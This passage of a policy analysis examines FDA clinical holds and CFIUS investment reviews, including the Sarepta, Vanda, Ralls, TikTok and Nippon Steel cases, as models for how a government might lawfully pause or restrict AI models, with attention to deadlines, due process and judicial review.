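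Three days later the company gave in and agreed to pause all shipments. Its chief executive, Doug Ingram, said the pause was necessary to keep a productive relationship with the FDA. On July 28 the agency recommended that shipments resume for patients who could walk, after concluding that the treatment had not caused the recent death of an eight-year-old boy in Brazil. BioSpace's *Consistency in the Chaos* (2025) recounted that the head of the biologics centre, Vinay Prasad, soon left his job and then, to general surprise, returned to it.

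The deaths gave the FDA a serious reason to act, and nothing in this sequence of events shows that it had a hidden motive. Still, the request was almost as effective as an order. It took a product off the market without a written finding that Sarepta could rebut or a final decision that a court could review. Sarepta's other therapies depended on the same officials, who had stopped several of its trials that day. AI developers are in a similar position if they receive "voluntary" requests from the government and also need its permission for something else.

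### What happened to companies that sued

Regenxbio and Vanda Pharmaceuticals brought four lawsuits against holds between 2019 and 2026. None of the first three ended with a judge striking down the hold.

In October 2019 the FDA stopped trials of Regenxbio's gene therapy for eye disease. The company sued three weeks later, alleging that the hold came "without notice or explanation" (Livornese, 2019, *Gene Therapy Company Sues FDA After Being Placed on Clinical Hold*). Officials had said only that the problem was with the delivery system. Regenxbio said the FDA was worried about surgical devices made by other companies, not the therapy itself, BioPharma Dive reported. In the suit, the company accused the FDA of breaking its own rule on explaining holds and challenged the part of the statute that lets the agency add grounds for holds by regulation.

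The FDA lifted the hold in January 2020, before any ruling on these claims. The law firm Jones Day describes a suit that matches this one, without naming its client, in *Biotechnology company persuades FDA to lift clinical hold on experimental gene therapy* (2019). At a hearing on emergency relief, the judge declined to dismiss the complaint. The suit may have led the FDA to act sooner, but Regenxbio may also have resolved the concern about the devices.

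Vanda challenged a partial hold in court and lost. It wanted to test tradipitant, a drug for the stomach disorder gastroparesis, in people for a year. The FDA refused to allow more than three months of treatment until Vanda ran a nine-month toxicity study in animals other than rodents, which in practice meant dogs, and it imposed the partial hold in December 2018. Vanda sued in February 2019, arguing that the agency had given no adequate scientific basis for its decision and had treated non-binding guidance as law.

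About eight days after Vanda sued, the FDA asked the court to return the case so it could better explain its decision. The court agreed, to let the agency "cure its mistakes", according to FindLaw's *Vanda Pharmaceuticals, Inc. v. Food and Drug Administration*. The FDA kept the hold and wrote a much longer justification, citing new studies. Vanda objected that the agency had invented reasons after the fact. The court disagreed, because FDA officials had discussed the drug's toxic effects in dogs before the lawsuit. It also held that the FDA did not have to consider Vanda's new evidence, and that Vanda could have submitted it in a request to lift the hold.

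The court ruled about a year after Vanda sued. Koblitz (2020), a lawyer who follows the FDA, wrote in *Paw Shucks* that the outcome did not surprise her. She thought it almost impossible to overcome judges' deference to the agency's science without clear error or malfeasance. The case also shows how much an agency gains by acting first. If courts treated a model-specific pause the same way, officials could issue a thinly reasoned order and strengthen the reasoning after the developer sued, while the model stayed offline.

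Vanda got a better result by negotiating over another partial hold, which prevented long-term studies of tradipitant for motion sickness. It had challenged the hold in a Florida court, but in October 2025 Vanda Pharmaceuticals (2025) announced that it would drop the case and that the FDA would quickly review the hold again. The agency then accepted that motion sickness comes in short episodes and is not chronic. It lifted the hold and no longer required a further six-month dog study, according to American Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA Lifts Partial Clinical Hold on Tradipitant for Motion Sickness*. Vanda returned to court in April 2026 over a hold on long-term safety research in gastroparesis patients, according to Bloomberg Law's *Vanda Sues FDA Over Suspended Drug Study for Stomach Disorder* (2026).

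Few companies litigate like Vanda, which has sued the government so often that FDA Law Blog's *Vanda-Lay Litigation Industries, Inc* (2024) lists its cases in a table. Most sponsors have good reasons to stay out of court. Supplying the missing data may take a few months, while a lawsuit can take a year and expose details of the drug to competitors. The company will also need the same agency's approval later. The FDA attributed a delay in a Vanda hearing to mass layoffs and the company's other lawsuits, according to Fierce Biotech's *Vanda sues FDA over hearing delay as agency points to mass layoffs*. Other sponsors could easily take that explanation as a warning, even if it fairly described the agency's workload.

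### Misuse, error and the case for caution

No case here proves that an FDA official used a hold to punish a company or extract a favour. This is only modest reassurance, because most holds are secret and judges have examined very few. The halt on foreign cell processing is the strongest example of the agency acting for reasons other than participants' safety, but officials announced their motive openly. Regenxbio's claim that the FDA stopped its trials without explanation remains an allegation. In Vanda's motion-sickness dispute, the agency changed its mind about a medical question, which looks like ordinary error. Incomplete filings and overworked reviewers seem to cause far more delay than bad faith does.

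A hold can harm a company even when it results from an honest mistake. Kweder and Hilscher warn that a long hold may exhaust a small company's money and end a promising programme. BioSpace's *FDA Policy Tracker 2026* (2026) reports that, until March 2026, the biologics centre also refused to consider products on hold for a designation that gives sponsors closer contact with its reviewers.

The FDA defends holds on the grounds that an unnecessary one usually delays a trial by months, while an unsafe trial can kill people. In 2022 it placed trials of magrolimab, a cancer drug from Gilead, on partial hold for about three months before letting most of the work resume. A later trial linked the drug to a higher risk of death, and Gilead stopped developing it for blood cancers. A hold also does not necessarily prevent a good treatment from being approved. In 2021 the FDA held trials of two gene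 therapies from Bluebird Bio after participants developed a bone-marrow disorder. It approved both the next year, after outside advisers concluded that the benefits outweighed the cancer risk.

Sponsors sometimes act before the FDA does. MacroGenics paused enrolment in a trial of its cancer drug lorigerlimab after serious safety events, including a treatment-related death, and told the FDA. The agency then imposed a partial hold that kept new patients out but let existing ones continue, according to CancerNetwork's *FDA Issues Partial Clinical Hold on Lorigerlimab Trial in Gynecologic Cancers*.

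Holds are harder to judge when the evidence comes from a different product. In January 2026 the FDA placed a hold on Regenxbio's gene therapy RGX-111 after a possible serious side effect in a five-year-old. It also placed one on RGX-121, a therapy for a related disease, because the products, patients and risks were similar. The company's shares fell by more than 20%, according to RTTNews' *REGENXBIO Plunges After FDA Places Clinical Hold On RGX-111 And RGX-121 Trials*. Waiting for a second child to be hurt would have been hard to defend, but an official who may stop one product because of another needs to explain what they have in common. The same would be true of two AI models built from the same weights.

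## CFIUS review: grounds, deadlines and limits on appeal

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) judges an investor, often on classified intelligence, whereas an FDA official who stops a drug trial is judging a product, usually on data that the sponsor supplied. President Gerald Ford set up the committee by executive order in 1975. Congress gave the President power to block foreign takeovers in 1988, and in 2018 it extended the law to many smaller investments. The statute is now section 4565 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, and the detailed rules are in Part 800 of the Treasury's regulations.

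### Who decides, and about which deals

The Secretary of the Treasury chairs the committee, which also includes the Departments of State, Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security, and the White House offices for trade and for science and technology policy. The Department of Agriculture joins for farm-related deals. The Secretary of Labor and the Director of National Intelligence are non-voting members. The Treasury names at least one lead agency for each case. Involving so many departments would make it hard for one official to pursue a grudge. It offers less protection against the President, who appoints the heads of all these bodies and is the only person who can prohibit a deal.

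The committee can act only on a "covered transaction". The oldest kind is a merger or takeover that could give a foreign person control of an American business. Control means the power to decide important matters, whether or not the investor uses it. The law also covers smaller stakes in businesses that handle critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, if the investor gets a board seat, access to unpublished technical information or a say in important decisions. The 2020 text of the regulations, on govinfo, gives the example of a 4% stake that qualifies because it comes with the right to observe board meetings. Some purchases of land near ports and military bases also count, as do changes in an existing investor's rights and schemes to evade review.

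Under other examples in the regulations, a foreign company does not acquire an American business merely by licensing its technology for armoured personnel carriers or by buying only its proprietary software. By the same reasoning, CFIUS probably could not stop a foreign customer from using an AI model, or even from buying a copy of its weights. Officials would need another law to do that, such as export controls.

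### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

The statute lists ten subjects for the committee to consider, including defence production, critical infrastructure and American technological leadership. An eleventh item lets the President or the committee add any other factor they think appropriate, even for a single case. Officials can therefore nearly always find a relevant ground, and are constrained mainly by the analysis they must do before acting.

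Before the committee suspends a deal, imposes conditions or refers the matter to the President, it must assess threat, vulnerability and consequence. Threat means the investor's intent and ability to harm national security. Vulnerability means the features of the American business that would let a hostile owner do harm, and consequence the damage that could reasonably follow. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Risk-based analysis* also requires the analysis to include "credible evidence demonstrating the risk".

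Suppose an investor with close ties to a foreign military wants to buy an American maker of guidance sensors. The ties are evidence of threat. If the firm is the only qualified supplier to a missile programme, that is a vulnerability, and the consequence depends partly on how long the Pentagon would need to find another supplier. If the same investor bought a bakery chain instead, the threat would be the same, but there would be very little to exploit. An AI agency could use this method too, but it would have to identify who might misuse a model, which capability they would use and how much damage they could do, so a worrying test score alone would not justify an order.

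The Director of National Intelligence must normally analyse the threat within 30 days after the committee accepts a case, and must identify any gaps in the intelligence. The director has no policy role on the committee, and the statute requires the committee to protect the independence of this analysis. This makes it somewhat harder for officials to decide a case first and then find a threat to justify the decision.

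Any committee member who sees an unresolved security concern must recommend action and contribute to the risk analysis. If the committee cannot agree, members who favour a different recommendation must justify it in writing. If the committee remains split on whether to recommend prohibition, it sends the case to the President, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Completion or termination of investigation and report*.

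### The deadlines

Most filings are voluntary, but investors must file for certain deals involving critical technologies, and for some where a foreign government has a substantial interest in the buyer. They can send either a full notice or a declaration, a form that should generally be no longer than five pages.

| Stage | Time limit | Possible results |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment of a declaration | 30 days | Clearance, a request for a full notice, a statement that the committee cannot decide, or a review that it opens itself |
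| Response to a draft or formal notice | 10 business days, if the parties accept that the law covers the deal | Comments, or acceptance of a formal notice |
| Review | 45 days from acceptance | Clearance or an investigation |
| Investigation | 45 days | Clearance, with or without conditions, or referral to the President |
| Extension of the investigation | 15 days, once | As above |
| President's decision | 15 days | A public announcement |

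A full notice can therefore take 120 days from acceptance to the President's announcement. Congress added the extension in 2018, when it also lengthened the review from 30 days to 45, according to the notes to the U.S. Code's *Authority to review certain mergers, acquisitions, and takeovers*.

The extension is for "extraordinary circumstances", and the head of the lead agency must ask for it. The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) defines these circumstances as a force majeure event, meaning one outside the government's control, or a need to protect national security. The second half of that definition could describe almost any difficult CFIUS case, so the restraint comes mostly from practice. The Treasury Department promised in its *FAQs on Updates to Part 800* not to use the extension for routine matters, and officials extended only eight cases among the notices filed in 2025.

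Officials use most of the time they ordinarily have. According to CFIUS's annual report for 2025, published in August 2026, the median was 45 days for cases that closed in review and 91 days for those that closed in investigation. The committee says it cleared 67% of all deals within the 30-day assessment or the first 45-day review.

These figures exclude government shutdowns. Every deadline stops when government funding lapses, and the lapses between October 2025 and April 2026 stopped deadlines for more than 120 days in total. An emergency AI law with the same clause could keep a model offline for months because of an unrelated budget dispute.

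A missed deadline does not clear the deal, though it can clear a new drug trial. The parties want a written notice that the committee has finished. After that, officials can reopen the case only if someone gave them false or incomplete material information, or if a party materially breached its security conditions and no other remedy would be adequate.

### Talks, refiling and deals nobody reported

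Much of the time a case takes falls outside the statutory limits. The 45-day review does not begin until the committee accepts a formal notice, and the regulations encourage the parties to talk to officials and send a draft before they file. In 2025 the committee took an average of 5.35 business days to comment on a draft and 3.44 to accept a formal notice. It must explain every material gap it finds, but it can find new ones in the next draft.

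The parties can also withdraw a notice, if the committee approves, and file again, which restarts the review. The table compares two versions of a hypothetical deal that the committee eventually recommends against. In one, the parties never withdraw. In the other, they withdraw twice, each time on the last day of the investigation, and the committee accepts each new notice two days later.

| Step | Never refiled | Refiled twice |
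|---|---|---|
| Committee accepts the notice | June 3, 2026 | June 3, 2026 |
| Review ends | July 17 | July 17 |
| Investigation ends | August 31 | August 31; parties withdraw |
| Committee accepts the second notice | | September 2 |
| Second review ends | | October 16 |
| Second investigation ends | | November 30; parties withdraw |
| Committee accepts the third notice | | December 2 |
| Third review ends | | January 15, 2027 |
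| Third investigation ends | | March 1 |
| Last day for the President to announce a decision | September 15, 2026 | March 16, 2027 |
| Total, counting the first and last days | 105 days | 287 days |

A 15-day extension would move the first deal's last day to September 30. The second deal takes more than nine months, even though officials meet every deadline.

Parties often withdraw and refile notices. They withdrew 61 of the 207 notices they filed in 2025, and refiled in 51 of those cases. According to Clifford Chance's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the long shutdown that autumn probably contributed to the rise in refilings. The committee said most parties withdrew after hearing that their deal posed a security risk, because they wanted more time to consider its terms.

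That explanation is plausible, and a strict deadline could hurt the companies it was meant to protect. If officials had to finish by day 90, they might recommend against a deal that needed only another week of negotiation. But parties who expect a prohibition if they refuse to refile have little choice. Congress seems to have seen this danger, at least for declarations, the short form of filing, because it forbade the committee to suggest withdrawing and refiling one except to correct material errors or omissions. It put no such limit on full notices. A developer whose model was offline during the talks would feel even more pressure to refile.

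The committee can also open a case on a deal that nobody reported, including one that closed years ago. HSF Kramer's *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026) notes that this power never expires. But under the regulations, an individual agency may start such a case only within three years after the deal closes. After that, only the committee's chair can start one, after consulting the other members. The decision to start a case must come from an official at roughly the level of under secretary or above.

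In 2025, officials identified thousands of possible unreported deals. They looked into 90, opened formal inquiries into 62 and asked for a filing in nine. Few companies are affected, but the threat of a late review gives others a strong reason to file voluntarily.

### Suspension, mitigation agreements and penalties

The committee can suspend a proposed deal that "may pose a risk" to national security while the deal is under review or investigation. The statute requires a risk analysis but no prior hearing or judge's approval. This is the closest equivalent in CFIUS law to a provisional order against an AI model. The suspension can last only as long as the review or investigation. If the parties refile, it can last through a second round, and the committee can set other interim protections between rounds.

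If the deal has already closed, the committee can impose temporary conditions on the owner instead. It imposed interim measures for two of the notices filed in 2025 and negotiated them for a third.

A mitigation agreement is the usual way to let a risky deal go ahead. The company might have to keep certain designs from its foreign owner, store data only in the United States, separate its computer networks or appoint a government-approved director. The committee may accept or impose such terms only if it finds they resolve its security concerns. It must also consider whether they are likely to work and whether officials can verify compliance. Many of these terms would suit a restriction on an AI model.

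The Treasury and at least one other agency monitor each recent agreement. They inspect sites, question executives and require regular reports, and some companies must pay for outside auditors. The committee was monitoring 234 sets of agreements and conditions at the end of 2025. Agencies made 40 site visits that year, while Wiley Rein's *CFIUS 2024 Annual Report* lists 79 for 2024. The government shutdown may explain part of the fall.

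These agreements need not have an end date, but the statute requires the Treasury Secretary and the lead agency to review them periodically and to end or amend any that a threat no longer justifies. Officials terminated 23 agreements in 2025, equal to about a tenth of the number still in force at the end of the year.

If a company breaks its agreement, the committee can fine it, ask a court for an injunction, or require it to report new covered deals for up to five years. The largest fine described in *Are CFIUS Decisions Legally Vulnerable?* (Brower and Weigel, 2025) was $60 million, which T-Mobile US paid for breaching a 2018 agreement. The committee issued five penalties in 2024. For 2025, it reported two formal findings that companies had failed to make a mandatory filing.

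### How rarely a case reaches the President

The annual report also shows how seldom the government has to issue a prohibition.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2016–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices | 209 | 207 | 2,263 |
| Investigations | 116 | 114 | 1,261 |
| Notices withdrawn | 49 | 61 | 555 |
| Presidential decisions | 2 | 2 | 9 |

The totals count a refiled deal more than once, so they overstate the number of separate deals. Security measures or conditions applied to 25 of the notices from 2025, about 12%. CFIUS cleared 15 of these under a mitigation agreement or order. Kirkland's *CFIUS at 50* (2026) reports that the 12% rate was unchanged from 2024, while the number of abandoned deals rose.

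In seven of the 2025 cases, the parties abandoned their deal because the committee could find no adequate safeguards or because they rejected its terms. In three others, they withdrew for commercial reasons. Withdrawals over security objections ended more than three times as many deals as presidential orders did. Some of those investors may not have been entitled to what they lost. But a company that withdraws never gets a presidential decision, and outsiders usually don't learn why the deal failed.

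### The President's two findings

The President may suspend or prohibit a covered deal for as long as the President thinks appropriate, and may ask a court to force the sale of a business the investor already owns. The President issued two orders on notices filed in 2025, and both required such a sale.

Before acting, the President must find "credible evidence" for believing that the foreign investor might take action that threatens to impair national security. The statute does not define "credible evidence". The word "might" makes the standard easy to meet, since the President need not show that harm is likely or that the investor has done anything wrong. Intelligence about the investor's ties to a foreign government could be enough. Bare suspicion should not be enough, but the President judges whether the evidence is credible.

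The President must also find that no other law, apart from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, gives adequate and appropriate authority to deal with the danger. That act lets the President restrict foreign transactions in a declared emergency. A prohibition is therefore something of a last resort. If export controls would keep a sensitive design out of foreign hands, for instance, the President is supposed to rely on them. An AI law could usefully copy this requirement, because it would make officials explain why a narrower measure would not be enough.

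### What a court may review

Under the statute, neither the President's decision to suspend or prohibit a deal nor the two findings are "subject to judicial review", so a court cannot review whether the evidence was credible or whether another law would have been enough. The requirements still affect how government lawyers prepare an order, but an investor cannot enforce them.

Courts may still decide whether the procedure before a presidential order was constitutional, despite the bar on reviewing the order itself. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, held this in a case that the Chinese-owned company Ralls brought over its wind farms. Since 2018, only that court has been able to hear challenges to actions or findings under the statute. If it needs classified evidence, it reads the material privately, without showing it to the investor.

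The law on challenging the committee itself is less settled. Brower and Weigel think an investor could probably contest a final order or penalty from the committee under the Administrative Procedure Act. They doubt this would work against a recommendation to the President, which has no legal effect of its own and is therefore not final agency action. They also think an investor could argue that the deal was never a covered transaction. TikTok's owner made that argument in a suit that was still undecided when they wrote.

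Fines may be open to challenge on a different ground, the right to a jury trial. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled in *SEC v. Jarkesy* that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose civil penalties for fraud through internal proceedings, because the defendant had a right to a jury. A company accused of breaking a mitigation agreement could argue that its case resembles an ordinary contract dispute and also belongs before a jury. The committee has largely avoided the question by settling. Of the seven penalties for breached agreements that Brower and Weigel counted, it appears to have imposed only one without a negotiated resolution.

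Since the *Ralls* decision, the committee has sent investors a letter before acting against them, with an unclassified summary of the risk and the unclassified evidence behind it. The letter omits the committee's analysis of why the law covers the deal, so an investor who disputes jurisdiction has to guess at the reasoning. The letter usually arrives at least a few days before the committee acts, and no court has said how much time an investor must get to respond.

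## Three disputed CFIUS cases: Ralls, TikTok and Nippon Steel

CFIUS began sending investors its reasons because it lost a lawsuit over four small wind farms in Oregon. In that case and in the later disputes over TikTok and U.S. Steel, the President issued an order and the company sued. No court ruled on whether the President was right to call the deal dangerous.

### Ralls and the wind farms near a bombing range

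Ralls Corporation was an American company owned by two Chinese executives of Sany Group, a manufacturer whose wind turbines Ralls wanted to show to American buyers. In March 2012 it bought four companies that held land rights, permits and power contracts for wind farms in north-central Oregon. Three of the sites were within seven miles of airspace that the Navy restricts for bombing practice, and the fourth was inside it. Ralls moved the fourth site at the Navy's urging, but the new location was still in the restricted airspace.

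Ralls notified CFIUS of the purchase on June 28, after learning that the Defense Department would otherwise trigger a review. On July 25 the committee ordered it to stop construction, stay off the sites and clear away stored materials within five days. On August 2 it also barred any sale until Ralls had removed everything, including concrete foundations, and had given officials ten business days to object. Neither order identified the threat or the evidence for it. On September 28 President Barack Obama prohibited the purchase. His *Order Regarding the Acquisition of Four U.S. Wind Farm Project Companies* (2012) gave Ralls 90 days to sell and 14 days to clear the sites.

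The Treasury Department defended the government's action by citing the restricted airspace and a threat analysis by the intelligence agencies. It did not explain what a Chinese owner might do there. The New York Times (2012) reported that the Navy used the site to test drones and radar-jamming aircraft, so surveillance was an obvious worry.

Critics suspected election-year politics. Republicans, including Obama's opponent Mitt Romney, were accusing him of weakness towards Beijing. Greentech Media found the political risk to Obama obvious but could not easily judge the security risk. Ralls complained more concretely that many foreign-made and foreign-owned turbines already stood in or near the same airspace. Government lawyers conceded in court that other foreign-owned turbines stood nearby. This is some evidence of unequal treatment, but not of a bad motive, because the committee assesses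 the owner as well as the location.

Ralls sued in September 2012 to have the orders struck down, arguing that it had a right to see the evidence and answer it. A trial judge dismissed the case, but a three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit reversed the dismissal on July 15, 2014. Henderson (2014) wrote the panel's opinion, *Ralls Corporation v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States*.

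The government first argued that the statute barred the case. The judges held that a statute bars a constitutional claim only if there is clear and convincing evidence that Congress intended it to, and they found none. The government next argued that Ralls had no legally protected property, since it had bought the companies knowing that a President might undo the deal. The judges held that Ralls owned the companies outright under Oregon law once the sale closed. Ralls had not given up its rights by filing after closing, because the regulations allowed that.

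The court relied on its own cases on foreign terrorist organisations to decide what procedure Ralls was due. In those cases, it had held that even a group with only a small American bank account must receive notice and a chance to respond. Due process therefore requires, at a minimum, that the government tell the affected company about the official action, give it access to the unclassified evidence and let it rebut that evidence. Ralls had met officials and answered their questions, but it could not address concerns it did not know about. Ralls did not have to show that its answers would have changed Obama's mind.

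The ruling left most of the government's power intact. Officials could still withhold classified evidence, and courts would not review the finding of a threat. The court also sent the claims against the committee's own July and August orders back to the trial judge without deciding them. It therefore did not decide how much notice the government must give before a provisional order, the question that would matter most to an AI developer facing an overnight shutdown.

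The appeals court did help companies that face short orders. The committee's August order had lasted only 57 days when Obama revoked and replaced it, and the trial judge had dismissed the claims against it as moot. The appeals court revived them, reasoning that agency actions typically lasting less than two years end too soon for courts to finish reviewing them, and that Ralls, which planned more wind farms, might well face the same treatment again. An AI developer could make this argument after a brief pause, and a developer that releases several models a year could easily show that another pause was possible.

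In November 2014 the trial judge ordered the government to hand over its unclassified evidence, and Ralls received 3,487 pages. According to Mondaq, officials withheld only parts of two documents as privileged, and the disclosure did not change the decision to make Ralls sell. The judge also refused to let Ralls sell assets worth $6 million for $50,000, according to *Judge Orders CFIUS to Disclose Unclassified Information to Ralls*, a note from the law firm Wiley Rein.

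Ralls and the government agreed to drop the litigation in November 2015, according to Welitzkin's *Lawsuit settlement seen as unlikely to affect CFIUS* (2015). North American Windpower's *Wind Developer Ralls Corp. vs. U.S. Government* reported that the government let Ralls sell to a buyer that officials had previously rejected. The law firm Steptoe suggested that officials settled partly to avoid a ruling on whether CFIUS could issue interim orders. Many lawyers doubted that it could, but the threat of an order helped the committee negotiate mitigation agreements. In 2018, Congress wrote a power to suspend deals into the statute.

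### TikTok and the deadlines that passed

In 2017 ByteDance bought Musical.ly without notifying CFIUS. Both companies were Chinese, but Musical.ly had operations in the United States. ByteDance reportedly used some of Musical.ly's software in its video app, TikTok, and CFIUS later opened a review of the purchase. On August 14, 2020, President Donald Trump ordered ByteDance to give up TikTok's American business within 90 days.

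Steven Mnuchin, then Treasury Secretary, said the committee had unanimously recommended the order to protect Americans' personal data. Officials feared that Chinese law could force ByteDance to hand over the data. The charge of misuse rested largely on Trump's statement earlier that month that a substantial part of the sale price should go to the Treasury, a payment that would not have protected anyone's data.

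ByteDance asked the D.C. Circuit in November 2020 to set the order aside. According to Brower and Weigel, the company argued that CFIUS could undo only what ByteDance had bought, and that ByteDance had developed most of TikTok itself. It also complained that no statute provided compensation for a forced sale. The court has not resolved either point. It suspended the case in 2021, after President Joe Biden took office, and the Justice Department had still not filed a response when Brower and Weigel wrote four years later. Meanwhile, TikTok negotiated over a mitigation agreement under which Oracle, an American software company, would guard American users' data, but the government eventually decided that this would not be enough.

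Congress then passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act in April 2024, which made it unlawful for app stores and hosting companies to distribute TikTok from January 19, 2025, unless ByteDance sold it. Violators could be fined up to $5,000 per user. The President could grant one extension of up to 90 days, but only by certifying to Congress that a sale was well advanced and that binding agreements were in place.

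TikTok challenged the Act on free-speech grounds and lost. The D.C. Circuit accepted that the law deserved demanding scrutiny but upheld it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland*. On January 17, 2025, the Supreme Court unanimously agreed with that result in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025). It relied on the government's concerns about data collection, which it called "well-supported", according to Bomboy's *Supreme Court allows TikTok ban to go into effect* (2025). The Court declined to consider classified evidence that the government had submitted and TikTok's lawyers could not see, and Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote separately that he was glad it had declined. Because the ruling concerned an Act of Congress, it did not settle whether the 2020 order was lawful.

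The deadline was two days away, on January 19, the day before Biden's term ended. Biden said he would not enforce it, according to *Supreme Court Rebuffs Free Speech Defense in Upholding TikTok Divestment* (Fitzhenry, 2025). TikTok shut down in the United States and came back almost immediately (Wiggin and Dana, *Supreme Court Update*, 2025). Trump, who had asked the Court to delay the ban, took office on January 20 and told the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days. He renewed that instruction repeatedly.

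| Date | Who set it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| November 12, 2020 | Trump, under the CFIUS statute | CFIUS extended it twice |
| December 4, 2020 | CFIUS | It passed, and the government did not enforce the order |
| January 19, 2025 | Congress | TikTok shut down briefly, then returned |
| April 5, 2025 | Trump | He extended it |
| June 19, 2025 | Trump | He extended it |
| September 17, 2025 | Trump | He extended it |
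| December 16, 2025 | Trump | He replaced it after approving the outline of a sale |
| January 23, 2026 | Trump | The sale closed the day before |

Trump never made the certification that the Act required for an extension. He didn't need to, because only the Attorney General can sue for the fines. The companies that distributed TikTok risked fines of up to about $850 billion, based on its 170 million American users. As Bloomberg's *Supreme Court Upholds Law That Threatens US TikTok Shutdown* anticipated, they had to decide whether to trust the government's assurances. Apple and Google kept the app out of their stores until February, when Attorney General Pam Bondi assured them in writing that they would not be liable.

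Under the final deal, a new joint venture runs the American app. Oracle and two investment firms, Silver Lake and MGX of Abu Dhabi, hold 15% each, and ByteDance keeps just under 20%. ByteDance licenses its recommendation algorithm to the venture, although the Act forbids a divested TikTok from cooperating with ByteDance to run one. Trump determined that the deal qualified under the Act because the venture would retrain the algorithm on American data, under Oracle's supervision.

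Congress had already decided how much delay was acceptable, and on what conditions. If the danger was as serious as Congress believed, Americans faced it for a year longer than the law allowed. The government can fairly say that the delays led to a sale and spared 170 million people the loss of a service they used. But they also gave Trump power over TikTok and its distributors, whose business depended on his signing the next extension. An AI law could have the same defect if only the executive can enforce its deadlines. Officials could be lenient with one developer while enforcing the law strictly against its competitors, and a competitor would struggle to find a court to hear its complaint.

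### Nippon Steel and a decision announced in advance

In December 2023 Nippon Steel, Japan's largest steelmaker, agreed to buy U.S. Steel for about $14.1 billion. The United Steelworkers union had already promised to support only a rival bidder, Cleveland-Cliffs, and it opposed the deal. The union had considerable influence in Pennsylvania, a swing state in the 2024 election.

On March 14, 2024, Biden publicly declared it vital that U.S. Steel remain "domestically owned and operated". The union endorsed him on March 20. The companies filed their notice with CFIUS that month, and the committee accepted it on March 26. In April, Biden told steelworkers that the company would stay American and added, "I promise you." Janet Yellen, the Treasury Secretary and chair of the committee, said she accepted his view but noted that he had not specifically called it a matter of national security.

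Officials normally won't confirm that a review exists, according to Law360 (2025). But Biden commented on the deal, and both parties' presidential candidates criticized it, reportedly before the committee had finished its analysis.

U.S. Steel and Nippon Steel's *Petition for Review* (2025) says that CFIUS identified no security concern for five months. The committee's first letter on the risks, a 17-page document, arrived on August 31, the Saturday of a holiday weekend. It warned that Nippon Steel's decisions could reduce American steelmaking capacity. CFIUS wanted an answer by Wednesday morning, which gave the companies one business day to respond. They sent about 100 pages and a set of proposed safeguards. The companies say that when they asked about the timing, staff replied that their instructions were to be in "listen mode".

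Formally, this looks much like the procedure the *Ralls* court required, since the companies learned the government's concerns and had a chance to answer them. They complained that their answer could not matter because Biden had already decided. They also said that staff had no authority to negotiate the safeguards, although such negotiation is normally a large part of a CFIUS case.

CFIUS referred the deal to Biden on December 23 without agreeing on a recommendation. The companies understood that the Defense, State and Treasury Departments thought the safeguards were enough, and that Katherine Tai, the U.S. Trade Representative, led the opposition. On January 3, 2025, Biden prohibited the deal. His order, published in the Federal Register as *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation by Nippon Steel* (2025), gave the companies 30 days to abandon the deal, and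 officials soon extended the deadline to June. According to Cleary Trade Watch (2025), this was the ninth presidential prohibition and the first against an investor from a close ally.

In *Statement on the President's Order Regarding the Proposed Acquisition*, Biden (2025) defended the decision by arguing that infrastructure, the car industry and defence manufacturing all need domestic steel. Mining Technology quoted a White House spokesperson as saying that he would never hesitate to protect the country's security and supply chains. The committee could legitimately consider domestic steel production, because domestic production for defence is one of the factors listed in the statute. The companies replied that U.S. Steel sold nothing to the military and that they had offered binding promises to maintain capacity. Biden announced his conclusion before anyone had done the analysis, so it is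 impossible to tell whether the analysis influenced him, though he may have sincerely believed that foreign ownership was dangerous.

The companies sued on January 6. They asked the D.C. Circuit to throw out the order and require a new, impartial review, but did not ask it to approve the merger. The Japan Times (2025) reported that they called the first review a "sham" in their opening brief.

### The second review and the golden share

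The court never ruled, because Trump, who had also opposed the deal, gave the companies the new review they had asked for. He ordered it on April 7 in the White House's *Review of Proposed United States Steel Corporation Acquisition*, and CFIUS sent him its members' views on May 21. In his order of June 13, also in the Federal Register, he affirmed both of Biden's findings, including that Nippon Steel might threaten national security. He also found that an agreement with the government could adequately reduce the danger. The prohibition would apply unless the companies signed such an agreement and complied with it.

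The companies closed the deal on June 18, according to Hunton's *Nippon Steel Completes Acquisition of US Steel Under National Security Agreement*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce records that the D.C. Circuit dismissed their suit twelve days later at their request.

The agreement gave the government a "golden share", a single share with special powers over the company. Fortune (2025) called such shares almost unheard of in the United States and noted that this one is perpetual. S&P Global (2025) listed several of its powers, and *Nippon Steel and U. S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement* (Friedman, McAllister and colleagues, 2025) outlined the other terms. The table compares the agreement with what the companies had offered Biden.

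| | Offer in 2024 | Agreement in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| New investment | At least $2.7 billion | About $11 billion by 2028 |
| Plant closures | CFIUS approval for ten years at most plants | President's consent for some closures |
| Headquarters | In Pittsburgh | Same, and moving it needs the President's consent |
| Company name | Unchanged | Same, and changing it needs the President's consent |
| Board | Mostly American citizens, some approved by CFIUS | Government also appoints a director |

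Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick put the investment at $14 billion and said the companies would need presidential approval to reduce or delay it, according to another Fortune (2025) article. Pennsylvania lawmakers said the higher figure included a new electric steel mill.

The government can reasonably defend much of this. The stated risk was a loss of steelmaking capacity, and both the investment and the limits on closures address it directly. A consent right is also easier to enforce than a promise, because officials can block a closure instead of suing afterwards. Lutnick argued that the terms protected steelworkers and American manufacturers.

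The terms on the company's name and headquarters location are harder to connect to capacity. They are more plausible as reassurance for Pennsylvania's voters, though the companies had volunteered similar promises a year earlier. The larger concession was money. Two Presidents found that the same buyer posed the same danger, but the second allowed the deal after the promised investment had roughly quadrupled. Nippon Steel may have judged the extra spending worthwhile, but a company will accept demanding terms when its only alternative is a prohibition that no court can review.

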